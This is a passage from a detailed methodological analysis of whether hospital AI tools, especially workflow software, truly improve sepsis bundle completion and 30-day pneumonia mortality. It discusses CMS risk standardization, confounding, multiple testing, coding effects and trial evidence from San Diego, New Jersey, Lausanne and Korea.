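Each percentage-point increase in sepsis bundle completion would mean one more completed bundle per 100 eligible patients, but the size of the September association and the tools that showed it are unconfirmed.

The California results give a rough idea of how higher completion might affect survival. Suppose a workflow tool raises the completion rate by ten points at a hospital with 1,000 eligible patients a year, about 190 of whom would die. One hundred more patients would then receive the whole bundle each year. In the full California sample, mortality was 0.1 points higher with the bundle than without it, with a confidence interval from 2.4 points lower to 2.6 points higher. Applied to those 100 patients, that interval runs from 2.4 fewer deaths a year to 2.6 more. For a two-point gap in completion, the range is about half a death a year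 in either direction.

If the tool gets early antibiotics to 100 patients who would otherwise have received them late, the central estimate is 3.8 fewer deaths, assuming the association with antibiotics is causal. That would be a large benefit from scheduling software, but the SEP-1 score might hardly change. A patient who gets antibiotics two hours sooner still counts as a failure if the second lactate test is missed.

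## What does lower 30-day pneumonia mortality show?

The pneumonia finding is about deaths, so it matters more to patients than the sepsis finding, but it is hard to interpret. A hospital's published pneumonia mortality rate is estimated with a statistical model, covers mainly older patients in traditional Medicare, and depends partly on how the hospital codes its sickest cases. It is unconfirmed which workflow AI capabilities were associated with lower mortality in the September analysis, or how much lower it was. Many of the deaths may have happened before hospitals answered the survey about AI.

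### Which patients and deaths count

CMS calculates the rate from insurance claims. The measure has long covered patients aged 65 or over in traditional Medicare, where the government pays hospitals directly. It excludes people in private Medicare Advantage plans, about half of all beneficiaries. In 2025 CMS began adding these patients to some related measures and shortening the usual data period from three years to two, so the details depend on the release used.

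A patient counts if pneumonia is the principal diagnosis, meaning the main reason for the stay. A patient whose principal diagnosis is sepsis also counts if pneumonia was present on arrival, unless the hospital coded the sepsis as severe on arrival. In the older terminology of billing codes, only "severe sepsis" involves organ failure. CMS excludes patients who were already in hospice care or who left against medical advice.

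CMS counts a death within the 30 days wherever it happens. If it counted only deaths in the hospital, a hospital could improve its rate by sending dying patients elsewhere sooner. Rhee and colleagues found such a pattern in sepsis, where deaths in hospital fell while discharges to hospice rose. But much of the 30-day window lies outside the hospital's control. If a patient goes home after five days, software that schedules nurses can't affect their care for the other 25. If a hospital transfers a patient who then dies, the death counts against the first hospital, so a small hospital's rate partly reflects care at the larger hospital that takes its sickest patients.

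CMS does not publish a rate for hospitals with fewer than 25 cases in the data period. Many small rural hospitals pass this threshold because pneumonia is common, but some have so few cases that one or two deaths would noticeably change their raw rate.

### How CMS calculates the rate

The published figure is a risk-standardized rate:

**risk-standardized rate = (predicted deaths ÷ expected deaths) × national rate**

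- Expected deaths are the number the model would forecast if an average hospital treated the same patients, given their ages and other illnesses.
- Predicted deaths are the number the model forecasts for those patients at this particular hospital, after taking its own record into account.
- The national rate is the share of all eligible patients in the country who died within 30 days.

A hypothetical hospital treats 200 pneumonia patients, and 30 die. The national death rate is 16%, but this hospital's patients were sicker than most, so the model estimates 36 expected deaths. The hospital had six fewer, though some of that difference may be luck. If the model counts 60% of the difference, or 3.6 deaths, predicted deaths are 36 − 3.6 = 32.4. The ratio of predicted to expected deaths is 32.4 ÷ 36 = 0.9, and the published rate is 0.9 × 16% = 14.4%.

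The model gives a hospital less credit, or less blame, when it has fewer patients. This is called shrinkage, because it pulls the rates of small hospitals toward the national average. Two more invented hospitals have the same raw death rate and equally sick patients, but very different published rates:

| | Small hospital | Large hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 50 | 600 |
| Expected deaths | 8 | 96 |
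| Actual deaths | 6 | 72 |
| Raw death rate | 12% | 12% |
| Share of the difference credited to the hospital | 25% | 80% |
| Predicted deaths | 7.5 | 76.8 |
| Published rate | 15.0% | 12.8% |

Shrinkage is sensible for a patient choosing a hospital, since six deaths instead of eight could easily be chance, but it distorts comparisons between groups of hospitals. If hospitals with AI really had mortality two points below the national average, the published difference would be about 1.6 points for hospitals as large as the second and only half a point for hospitals as small as the first.

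Aydin, Agac and colleagues (2026) found that higher AI adoption went with more admissions among 2,979 hospitals in the AHA's 2022 survey. The published rates of hospitals without AI are therefore probably pulled more strongly toward the national average. Usually this shrinks the gap between the two groups, but it can also create one. Suppose that the hospitals in a study all have true mortality of 15%, one percentage point below the national average, perhaps because better-run hospitals are more likely to answer surveys. With the weights above, large hospitals with AI would have a published rate of 15.2% and small ones without it 15.75%, so the study would find a gap of about half a point even though the two groups have the same true mortality.

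Researchers can avoid this problem by analyzing individual patients' claims and including the hospital's use of AI in the same model as each patient's age and illnesses. If they have only the published rates, they can at least compare hospitals with similar numbers of pneumonia cases.

### How large a difference would matter

A mortality gap of half a percentage point would be five deaths per 1,000 patients, or one death over the whole data period at the hypothetical hospital with 200 cases. These figures would equal lives saved by AI only if AI caused the entire gap.

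Other studies have found a link in the same direction. The preprint *AI Implementation in U.S. Healthcare and Its Association With Elder Mortality* combined AHA and CMS data with federal death records and found that more AI was associated with lower pneumonia mortality. The study described earlier, which followed 70 CMS indicators, also found a favorable trend.

This agreement is weaker support than three separate experiments would be, because the studies appear to use CMS scores for many of the same hospitals. The September analysis probably also uses AHA data, as at least one of the others does. If a group of well-run hospitals has both more AI and fewer pneumonia deaths, every study of those hospitals will find the link, whatever its cause. The repeated finding makes it less likely, however, that the link depends on how one team sorted hospitals.

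### The other outcomes, and the role of chance

The reported findings include only sepsis bundle completion, pneumonia mortality, and the procedures linked to robotics. It is unconfirmed whether the researchers tested other outcomes, including any that showed no link or an unfavorable one.

Those results would help a reader judge the pneumonia finding. CMS also publishes 30-day death rates for heart attack, heart failure, stroke, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and bypass surgery. Better nurse scheduling should help patients with heart failure about as much as patients with pneumonia, because both groups need close monitoring on the ward. If the researchers tested heart failure and found no effect, scheduling software is a less convincing explanation for the pneumonia result.

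*AI Implementation in U.S. Healthcare and Its Association With Elder Mortality* reports that hospitals with more AI had lower heart failure mortality and fewer readmissions, but also more high-risk opioid prescribing and a higher incidence of septic shock. These hospitals also had higher staff vaccination rates, which is hard to attribute to AI and suggests that they differed in other ways.

Testing more outcomes also produces more links by chance. Suppose researchers test five workflow tools against ten outcomes, and none of the tools has any effect on or real link with the outcomes. At the usual 5% threshold, they should expect 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 significant results, about half of them favorable to AI. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one favorable result is 72%, and the chance of two or more is 36%. Testing all 13 clinical and operational uses in the 2024 survey would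 mean 130 tests and an expected six or seven false findings.

The tests are not independent, because a hospital that has one tool often has others. A chance link between pneumonia mortality and scheduling software could therefore also appear for task automation, and the two results would seem to confirm each other.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a result would need a p-value below 0.001 to count as significant. *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* used this correction for its three comparisons between types of owner, and its main result remained significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.001. A less strict method controls the share of reported findings that are false, and its results are usually given as q-values. Johnson's q-value of 0.024 for robotics means that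 if he accepted every result with a q-value that low or lower, he should expect about 2.4% of them to be false.

It is unconfirmed whether the September researchers made such a correction. A correction would make chance a less likely explanation but would not address confounding.

The number of hospitals can also make a result look more certain than it is. Health systems often buy software for all their hospitals at once, so 20 hospitals with the same tool may represent a single decision. In the private-equity study, for example, the main difference in AI adoption was 24.5 percentage points and clearly significant. When the researchers accounted for hospitals belonging to the same system and also adjusted for region, the estimate fell to 19.6 points, with a confidence interval of −2.8 to 42.1, which includes zero.

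### Did the deaths come before the survey?

CMS normally publishes new pneumonia rates each summer, covering three years that end in June of the year before. The rates published in 2025 cover patients from July 2021 to June 2024. On the same schedule, the 2026 rates would cover July 2022 to June 2025.

The survey year and the release that the September researchers used are unconfirmed, and the possible combinations differ widely. The table assumes that hospitals answered at the end of the survey year.

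| AHA survey | Rates published in 2025 | Rates published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 18 months before the survey, 18 after | 6 before, 30 after |
| 2023 | 30 before, 6 after | 18 before, 18 after |
| 2024 | All 36 before | 30 before, 6 after |

If the researchers used the 2024 survey, as Johnson did, hospitals treated most or all of the pneumonia patients before describing their AI. This would not matter for hospitals that had used their tools for years, but a hospital that installed its software in 2024 would count as an AI user even for patients it treated in 2021.

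A dataset's dates can obscure this problem. *AI Implementation in U.S. Hospitals* compares 2023 AHA data with CMS quality scores from 2023 to 2025, so the outcomes appear to come later. But if the CMS dates are publication years, a pneumonia rate from 2023 covers patients treated no later than June 2022.

Benefits may take time to appear even after installation. The private-equity study cites estimates that hospital AI typically takes 18 to 24 months to produce a positive financial return. Clinical benefits could arrive sooner or later than that, but a tool is unlikely to have its full effect while staff are still learning to use it.

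Researchers could test whether the gap predates workflow AI by comparing hospitals' pneumonia mortality rates from well before its adoption. If hospitals that adopted it in 2023 already had lower mortality in 2017, by about the same margin, the software cannot explain the gap. An effect would be more believable if the gap appeared only after adoption.

Researchers would still need to compare adopters with other hospitals over the same years, because mortality has generally been falling. AONL, an organization for nurse leaders, describes a study of 715 US hospitals from 2019 to 2024 in which risk-adjusted in-hospital mortality fell significantly after the pandemic and returned to its earlier downward trend. A hospital that installed a scheduling tool in 2022 would probably have seen fewer deaths afterward even if the tool did nothing.

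### How coding can move deaths between measures

Many patients with pneumonia also have sepsis, and the hospital's choice of codes determines which measures include them. For a patient with infected lungs and failing kidneys, the hospital may code pneumonia as the principal diagnosis, or severe sepsis with pneumonia as a secondary diagnosis. The patient counts in the pneumonia death rate if the principal diagnosis is pneumonia. If it is severe sepsis that was present on arrival, the patient is excluded from that rate and may become eligible for SEP-1 instead.

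Suppose two hospitals each treat 200 patients with pneumonia, and 32 die at each. Each hospital has 20 patients with organ failure, 10 of whom die. The first hospital codes all 200 patients under pneumonia, so its raw pneumonia death rate is 32 out of 200, or 16%. The second codes the 20 with organ failure as severe sepsis, which removes them from its pneumonia rate. That rate is then 22 out of 180, or 12.2%, even though the same number of patients died.

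Risk adjustment removes part of this difference, because the second hospital's remaining patients are healthier and the model predicts lower mortality for them. But the model uses diagnosis codes from claims, which don't record a patient's blood pressure or lactate on arrival. Two patients of the same age with the same chronic illnesses can therefore look alike in the claims even if one is much closer to death.

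CMS has closed part of this gap. The measure once covered only patients with a principal diagnosis of pneumonia. CMS later added patients with a principal diagnosis of non-severe sepsis, but continued to exclude those with severe sepsis or a principal diagnosis of respiratory failure.

Workflow AI could affect these choices directly, since billing is one of the operational uses in the 2024 survey. Severe sepsis usually brings a higher payment than simple pneumonia, so hospitals have a financial reason to use billing software that searches charts for it. The private-equity study cites recent evidence that hospitals may be investing in AI that increases coding intensity. A hospital that installed such software to raise revenue could lower its published pneumonia mortality as a side effect.

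The results of *AI Implementation in U.S. Healthcare and Its Association With Elder Mortality* fit this explanation but are far from proving it. Hospitals with more AI had both lower pneumonia mortality and more septic shock, but they may have treated sicker patients. It is also unclear what the study's "incidence" of septic shock measures, because CMS's published hospital scores for septic shock measure how it is treated.

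The explanation fits the September findings less well. Moving the sickest patients into SEP-1 would tend to lower bundle completion, but the September researchers found it was higher. Software could still produce both results if it also added enough mild cases to SEP-1.

Researchers could check for this by comparing mortality among all patients who arrived with pneumonia, whether their principal diagnosis was pneumonia, sepsis or respiratory failure. If hospitals with workflow AI still had lower mortality, moving patients between these codes could not explain it. If the advantage disappeared, the software probably changed which diagnosis the deaths were counted under rather than the number of deaths.

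## Could hospital resources explain the better outcomes?

Hospital resources could explain part, and possibly all, of the September findings. Hospitals that belong to a health system or earn higher margins are more likely to have AI, and fewer sepsis patients die at hospitals with more nurses and specialists. If these are largely the same hospitals, those with AI will have better scores even if the software has no effect. Researchers can adjust for such differences when they have data on them, but it is unconfirmed which characteristics the September researchers adjusted for, or how.

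### Which hospitals have AI

The widest gap in predictive AI use is between hospitals that belong to a system and independent ones. In 2024, 86% of system hospitals used it, compared with 37% of independent hospitals, according to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025). The figures come from ASTP/ONC, the federal office for health information technology, which also found lower use among small, rural and government-owned hospitals.

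Size and location do not account for the whole gap. *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Chen and Yan, 2026) compared hospitals in the 2025 IT Supplement, adjusting for size, ownership, location, staffing and other characteristics. System hospitals were still 31 to 40 percentage points more likely to use each of three kinds of predictive or generative AI both inside and outside their health records. Hospitals in accountable care organizations, which can earn more by keeping costs down and quality up, were 18 to 22 points more likely to do so. These hospitals have a financial reason to improve care whether or not they buy AI, so that incentive could be a confounder in addition to hospital resources.

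Hospitals with more money were, however, more likely to use AI. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* grouped Epic hospitals by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. After adjustment, 67.6% of the top quarter had note-drafting AI, compared with 58.0% of the bottom quarter. Liu found that median annual operating expenses were $275 million among hospitals with high clinical AI scores and $54 million among those that reported no clinical AI. Much of that difference reflects hospital size, but the high-scoring hospitals also spent more per bed, at $1.82 million compared with $1.08 million.

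Hospital ownership is linked to both AI adoption and sepsis care. In the ambient AI study, adoption was 70.2% among nonprofit hospitals and 28.8% among for-profit ones. In Michigan, HMS scored the strength of hospitals' sepsis programs out of 28, and the typical score was 14.5 for for-profit hospitals and 21 for other hospitals. Researchers who don't account for ownership could therefore attribute the benefits of a better sepsis program to AI.

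### Nurses, specialists and survival

The best evidence that staffing is associated with survival comes from Cimiotti, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Registered Nurse Staffing With Mortality Risk of Medicare Beneficiaries*. They linked the 2018 AHA survey to the Medicare records of 702,140 older patients with sepsis at 1,958 hospitals. Of these patients, 26% died within 60 days of admission. Each extra hour of registered nurse care per patient per day was associated with 3% lower odds of death, or about six fewer deaths per 1,000 patients at that death rate.

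Patients at hospitals with an intensivist, a doctor who specializes in intensive care, had 16% lower odds of death, a difference of roughly three percentage points in the death rate. Like the September analysis, the study is observational, so other features of those hospitals may explain part of the difference. Whether or not intensivists cause it, patients at hospitals with AI will tend to survive more often if those hospitals employ more intensivists, even if AI has no effect.

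Staffing could affect bundle completion too, because nurses give the antibiotics and fluids. Cimiotti and colleagues cite a national survey of emergency departments in which 58% of physician directors and 48% of nurse managers named nurse staffing as the main cause of delays in treating sepsis.

In the study's data, the link between nurse staffing and survival was weaker before adjustment. Each extra hour of nursing was associated with only 1% lower odds of death, which was not statistically significant. This is probably because large and major teaching hospitals have more nurses per patient but also treat sicker patients, which hid some of the benefit. The same could happen with AI, so an unadjusted comparison can understate a tool's benefit as well as exaggerate it.

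Nurse staffing alone probably doesn't explain the September findings, because it would have to be linked to AI adoption as well as to outcomes. Chen and Yan found that hospitals in the top quarter for nurse staffing were no more likely than others to use AI. For machine-learning prediction, the difference was −0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −6.2 to 5.8. Ambient AI was more common where staff had more work. In the quarter of hospitals with the most visits and patient days per employee, 73.1% had it, compared with 61.7% in the quarter with the fewest.

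Some hospitals may buy AI because they are short of staff, which would make the technology look worse than it is. Neither study measured the workflow tools in the AHA's Annual Survey, so the pattern may differ for those tools. On this evidence, system membership, payment incentives and the quality of a hospital's sepsis program are more credible confounders than the number of nurses.

### A five-point gap from software that does nothing

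An invented example shows how large a gap system membership could produce if AI had no effect on bundle completion. It uses the real adoption rates for predictive AI but made-up completion rates.

| | Hospitals | With AI | Without AI | Bundle completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a system | 700 | 602 (86%) | 98 | 65% |
| Independent | 300 | 111 (37%) | 189 | 55% |
| All | 1,000 | 713 | 287 | 62% |

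The averages for hospitals with and without AI are:

- **With AI:** (602 × 65 + 111 × 55) ÷ 713 = 63.4%
- **Without AI:** (98 × 65 + 189 × 55) ÷ 287 = 58.4%

Completion is five percentage points higher at hospitals with AI, but the gap disappears when researchers compare hospitals of the same type. Completion is 65% at system hospitals and 55% at independent hospitals, with or without AI.

The gap arises because 84% of the hospitals with AI belong to systems, compared with 34% of those without it. Membership differs by 50 percentage points, and completion is 10 points higher among members, so the gap is 0.50 × 10 = 5 points. The same arithmetic works for any yes-or-no characteristic. Suppose 80% of hospitals with workflow AI had an intensivist, compared with 50% of the others. If sepsis mortality is three points lower at hospitals with an intensivist, as the nurse-staffing study roughly implies,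 hospitals with AI would have about nine fewer deaths per 1,000 sepsis patients (0.30 × 3 = 0.9 points), even if the scheduling software had no effect.

### Regression and weighting

Researchers usually adjust for many characteristics at once, and the commonest method is regression. It fits an equation that estimates how the outcome differs between hospitals with and without AI when their other characteristics are the same. In the example, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the equation is:

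**completion = 55 + 10 × system + 0 × AI**

If researchers leave system membership out, the best-fitting equation becomes:

**completion = 58.4 + 5.0 × AI**

Both equations are correct descriptions of the data, but only the first gives the effect of AI.

Real studies can fall between these two cases, with some adjustment but not enough. *AI Adoption and Hospital Performance* (Aydin, Agac and colleagues, 2026) adjusted only for the number of beds, in eight categories. Its results imply that hospitals with all five workflow tools spent about 54% more on payroll than hospitals in the same bed category with none. They also had about twice as many admissions, including an allowance for outpatient care.

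Hospitals with AI spent about 22% less on payroll per admission, but about 15% more per day of care. This could happen if the hospitals without AI keep their patients longer, as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals do. Bed count does not distinguish those hospitals from general ones, so a study that adjusted only for bed count would be comparing different kinds of hospital.

Weighting is an alternative to regression. Researchers use each hospital's characteristics to estimate its probability of having AI, then weight the hospital by one divided by the estimated probability of its actual status, with or without AI. Survey researchers use the same principle to correct for hospitals that do not respond.

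In the example, an independent hospital with AI gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.37 = 2.7, because relatively few independent hospitals have AI. A system hospital with AI gets 1 ÷ 0.86 = 1.16. The 111 independent hospitals with AI then count as 300 and the 602 system hospitals with AI as 700, the same mix as in the whole sample. Reweighting the hospitals without AI gives them the same mix, and both groups then average 62%.

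This weighting works only if there are enough hospitals both with and without AI. If 98% of the system hospitals had AI, only 14 would lack it, and each would get a weight of 50. One unusually good or bad hospital among the 14 could change the national estimate. Predictive AI is becoming common enough in system hospitals to cause this problem, but workflow AI is less common.

### How a doubly robust estimate works

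A doubly robust method combines the two approaches. Whether the September researchers used one is unconfirmed, but Johnson did in his dissertation on US counties. For each county, the method calculates:

**m₁(X) − m₀(X) + A × (Y − m₁(X)) ÷ e(X) − (1 − A) × (Y − m₀(X)) ÷ (1 − e(X))**

- **X** stands for the county's measured characteristics, and **Y** for its outcome.
- **A** is 1 if the county has the technology and 0 if it doesn't.
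- **m₁(X)** and **m₀(X)** are the outcomes that a regression predicts for the county with and without the technology.
- **e(X)** is the estimated probability that the county has the technology.

The estimated effect is the average over all counties. The first two terms are the regression's estimate, and the other two correct it using the gap between each county's actual and predicted outcomes.

Suppose the regression for the invented hospitals wrongly omits system membership. It then predicts 63.44% for every hospital with AI and 58.41% for every hospital without it, which implies an effect of 5.03 points. But if the probabilities of having AI are right, the weighted average is 62% in both groups. The correction is therefore 62 − 63.44 = −1.44 points for hospitals with AI and 62 − 58.41 = 3.59 points for those without it. Adding the first correction to the regression estimate and subtracting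 the second gives 5.03 − 1.44 − 3.59 = 0, which is the true effect.

The method also works if the regression is right and the probabilities are wrong. The regression then predicts 65% and 55% exactly, so there is nothing to correct, and the estimate is again zero.

A doubly robust method gives researchers two chances to choose the right equation, but it fails if both models omit system membership. Every hospital then has the same estimated 71.3% probability of having AI, the corrections average zero, and the false effect of 5.03 points remains. The same problem arises whenever researchers have no data on an important characteristic, because they can't include it in either model.

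### What researchers could adjust for

If the September analysis used AHA data, it could have adjusted for factors such as number of beds, ownership, teaching status, system membership and expenses. It could also have adjusted for nurse staffing, since Cimiotti and colleagues calculated nurse hours from the AHA survey.

Other advantages are harder to find in national data. Liu had no direct measure of digital budgets, vendor contracts, implementation teams or specialized technical staff, so he used operating expenses, payroll and similar figures as substitutes. Chen and Yan also had no measure of the resources hospitals devoted to implementing AI. A hospital with capable managers and a strong technical team could install AI early and also run a good sepsis program. Researchers who adjusted for every item in the AHA survey might still attribute the sepsis program's benefits to the software.

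The CDC required hospitals in its national infection-tracking network to answer 14 questions about their sepsis programs, and 97% of the hospitals did. If researchers could link these answers to individual hospitals, they could compare hospitals with equally strong programs.

Adjusting for resources that the software itself changes can also give a wrong answer. If scheduling software puts more nurses on a busy ward and patients there do better, the extra nursing hours are part of the software's benefit. A study that compares only hospitals with equal nursing hours would leave out that benefit. Researchers can avoid this by adjusting for staffing levels from before each hospital installed the software.

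### Do the robotics results argue against resources?

In the September analysis, robotics had fewer links with outcomes than workflow AI, and those links concerned procedures. The specific procedures and outcomes, and the size of the differences, are unconfirmed.

Robotics was linked to procedures, where a robot might plausibly make a difference, but not to higher bundle completion or lower pneumonia mortality. This narrow pattern suggests that resources don't explain everything. Surgical robots are expensive, and hospitals that can afford them should also have more money for nurses, specialists and sepsis programs, which should have improved bundle completion and pneumonia mortality too.

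This check is reasonable but weak, mainly because different kinds of hospital may adopt robots and workflow AI. A hospital buys a robot if it does a lot of surgery and can raise the capital. It may get scheduling software because its parent system bought a license for every site. In Liu's study, expenses per bed contributed more than twice as much to predictions of clinical AI, which included robotic surgery, as to predictions of operational AI. Patient volume mattered relatively more for operational AI. If system membership is associated with better sepsis care and surgical capital is not, resources could produce the pattern in the September analysis.

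The link with procedures could also have other causes. Hospitals with robots probably have experienced surgeons and do more operations, and both could improve results without the robot.

To show that the patterns for workflow AI and robotics really differ, the September researchers would have needed to test the difference between the two estimates. Suppose workflow AI is associated with pneumonia mortality 0.5 points lower, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.9, and robotics with mortality 0.3 points lower, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.7. Only the first result is statistically significant, but the intervals overlap so much that the true differences in mortality could be the same. Chen and Yan give a similar warning about their own results.

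By contrast, Johnson found that counties whose hospitals used robotics had better access to care, better health outcomes and fewer years of life lost to premature death. Surgical robots are unlikely to explain most of such a broad pattern. Although his study compared counties instead of hospitals, it supports the suspicion that expensive technology tends to be found in places that are healthier for other reasons.

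### Do other national studies support the findings?

Three other national analyses have compared AI with health or quality of care, using much of the same data:

| Analysis | What it compared | Data on AI | Data on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | 3,143 counties | 2024 AHA survey | County Health Rankings |
| *AI Implementation in U.S. Healthcare and Its Association With Elder Mortality* | Counties | AHA | CMS scores and CDC death records |
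| *AI Implementation in U.S. Hospitals* | 3,092 hospitals | 2023 AHA data | CMS scores |
| September analysis | 6,166 hospitals | Probably AHA | Probably CMS scores |

Johnson's estimate for automating routine tasks, 933 fewer years of life lost per 100,000 people, is too large to be a believable effect of hospital software. The measure counts years lost to deaths before age 75, so a death at 50 counts as 25 years. The estimate is equivalent to preventing about 37 deaths at age 50 per 100,000 people every year, or about 187 deaths at age 70. By comparison, sepsis kills roughly 100 per 100,000 Americans each year across all ages.

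Confounding is a more likely explanation for most of that figure. Johnson's regressions controlled for state policy, the local environment, health behaviors, socioeconomic conditions, population and region. These variables describe the places where people live, so differences in hospital finances and staffing could still affect the results. Even the local controls may be too coarse, since two counties with the same average income can differ in many ways that affect how long people live.

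Johnson also found that unhealthy behavior was associated with less premature death than expected in counties where hospitals had AI, and he interprets this as AI protecting people from some of the harm. But a county with a well-equipped hospital may also have more family doctors, pharmacies and addiction clinics, which could protect people in the same way.

The preprint on deaths among older people has a similar problem. Counties with more hospital AI had fewer deaths among older residents from all causes, circulatory disease and respiratory disease. Many of these people would not have been in a hospital when workflow AI could have helped them, so such a broad link looks more like a difference between places than an effect of software. But hospital wealth alone does not explain why the same counties had a higher rate of high-risk opioid prescribing.

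Location may also confound the comparison. *AI Implementation in U.S. Hospitals* reports that AI was concentrated in certain areas and that more than 67% of it did not match critical needs such as shortages of health care providers. A hospital in an area with enough doctors can more easily hire staff and arrange good follow-up care, which may prevent pneumonia deaths within the 30-day window. The characteristics associated with AI adoption also differed between regions, so a national regression that assumes, for example, that local income has the same link with adoption everywhere could leave regional differences uncorrected.

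These studies offer some support for the September findings, but they are not independent confirmation. Johnson measured a different outcome from the others, so his result adds to theirs. But all three studies rely on hospitals' answers to the AHA, so, as with the pneumonia results, an advantage that none of them measures will bias them all in the same direction.

Results from the shared data have also been inconsistent. The preprint on older people linked AI to fewer hospital readmissions, but the study of 70 CMS indicators described in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* found an unfavorable trend in readmissions at hospitals with AI.

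A study inside one large health system would be a more independent check. Hospitals in the same system share an owner, a purchasing department and often much of their technical staff, so they differ less in the advantages that national surveys miss. If the system installed a workflow tool at some hospitals a year before others, researchers could see whether sepsis and pneumonia care improved sooner at the hospitals that got it first. The result would be most convincing if the system chose the order by lottery, because managers might otherwise start with the hospitals they expected to do best.

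## Have hospital AI tools improved care in direct tests?

Several AI tools have improved hospital care in direct tests, but the evidence is stronger for faster treatment and higher SEP-1 scores than for survival. Two randomized trials found fewer deaths. Most other reports of lives saved come from before-and-after comparisons, which cannot rule out other causes. None of these tests involved software that schedules staff, so they support the September findings only indirectly.

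### Faster feedback on sepsis charts

*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* reports a trial in two San Diego emergency departments from December 2024 to July 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 33 senior physicians to receive quick feedback on their sepsis patients and 33 to receive the usual feedback. Both groups worked in the same departments, so hospital wealth and management could not explain a difference between them.

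When a sepsis patient was discharged, a small language model (Meta's Llama 3.1 8B) was run on the chart three times to assess whether the care met SEP-1, and the majority answer was used. Three specialists checked every eligible case and made the final decision, which matched the model's answer 92% of the time. Physicians in the feedback group then got an email that either congratulated them or explained which step they had missed and how to improve the care or the record. Some also got a call from the director of the sepsis program. Physicians in the control group got such feedback only if their case was among the 20 a month that the health system reports to CMS, and it came three or four months late.

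The feedback came too late to help the patient it concerned, so it could only benefit the physician's later patients. Among 301 patients, SEP-1 compliance was 82.9% in the feedback group and 70.1% in the control group. The modeled difference was 13.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.5 to 23.4.

Most of the gain came from the fluid step, which physicians missed for 1.7% of patients in the feedback group and 13.2% in the control group. A physician can pass this step by giving the full amount or by recording a good reason to give less, such as heart failure. Better record-keeping seems to have made most of the difference. In each group, 19 of the patients with reported fluid volumes received less than the full amount, but the step was failed for 16 patients in the control group and only three in the feedback group. If all the failures were among those 19, three control patients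 passed with less fluid, compared with 16 in the feedback group. Heart failure and kidney disease were less common in the feedback group, so its physicians probably didn't have more reasons to hold back fluid. Physicians missed antibiotics at similar rates, 4.4% in the feedback group and 5.0% in the control group.

Patients did not clearly benefit. In the feedback group, 25 of 180 patients (13.9%) died within 30 days, compared with 13 of 121 (10.7%) in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. Admissions to intensive care were almost equal. The trial was far too small to show whether the feedback affected deaths. Researchers would need about 7,700 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 12% to 10%.

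The trial tested the AI together with personal feedback, which can work without AI. The researchers cite a review in which such feedback raised the desired practice by an average of 6.2 points across many settings. The AI made it practical to review every case promptly. The director who phoned physicians was also one of the three specialists who decided whether a case passed, which could have influenced close decisions. According to UC San Diego Health, three of the researchers cofounded and hold equity in Clairyon, a digital health start-up that received part of the study's funding.

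### Rapid-response alerts in New Jersey

A deterioration score, unlike the San Diego tool, warns staff while they can still help the patient. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital system, tested one called the Epic Deterioration Index. It draws on 31 items in the health record, including vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments, and updates every 15 minutes (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*).

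When a patient's score passes 60, the system sends an alert to the phones of the rapid response team, critical care staff who assess patients on the wards. The team decides whether the patient needs more treatment or a transfer. To limit unnecessary alerts, the system sends none for patients who are already receiving intensive or comfort care, or who had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

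The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. The in-hospital death rate fell from 23.1% before the system to 18.6% afterward. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, so more patients got an early assessment, as the hospitals intended. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

RWJBarnabas Health compares patients before and after the change and mentions no comparison hospitals without the alerts. The raw death rate fell 4.5 points from 23.1%, a 24% reduction in the odds of death. After adjustment for patients' risk, the reduction in the odds was 18%, so differences between the earlier and later patients account for about a quarter of the improvement. From the same starting rate, an 18% reduction in the odds would lower the death rate by 3.3 points, to 19.8%. Differences the researchers could not measure, or a general decline in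 mortality, might explain more of the improvement.

The hospitals also trained clinicians, monitored the tool's performance and spent years refining the alerts at their academic medical center before extending them to the other ten hospitals. The researchers attribute the result to the software and these changes together, including greater awareness among staff. A hospital that buys the same score but has no rapid response team to act on it is unlikely to get the same result.

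As with sepsis records, closer monitoring could add milder cases to the high-risk group. Nurses may record observations more promptly once a score can trigger a call to a team, so patients with brief problems may cross the threshold more often.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes a test of the same index in four units of one academic hospital. The test used a stronger design, regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who should be almost equally ill. The main outcome was escalation of care, such as rapid response calls and transfers to intensive care, rather than survival.

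### Comparison groups in Lausanne and Korea

Two other research teams tried to separate the effect of AI from general improvement. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* (Despraz, Matusiak and colleagues, 2026) compared wards in a sepsis program at Lausanne University Hospital with wards outside it. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studied three South Korean hospitals that introduced a warning score at different times.

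In Lausanne, an algorithm called HERACLES labels each six-hour segment of a patient's stay as no sepsis, possible sepsis or confirmed sepsis. It does this after the patient has left, so it doesn't alert staff during the stay. Its results feed dashboards that show wards how well they are treating sepsis. The Lausanne program also gave doctors a standard set of tests to order for suspected sepsis, had specialists review those cases, and trained ward staff before the launch and twice a year afterward.

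From 2020 to 2024, in-hospital mortality among patients flagged by HERACLES fell from 20.5% to 15.3% for stays entirely within program wards. In the control wards it rose from 6.5% to 11.7%, but the rise was not statistically significant. The share of stays with a sepsis diagnosis code more than doubled in the program wards, from 1.55% to 3.58%, and hardly changed in the control wards.

The control wards were a poor match because they treated orthopedic, heart, neurological and cancer patients. Their initial sepsis mortality was less than a third of the program wards' rate, so their trend is weak evidence of what would have happened on a general medical ward without the program.

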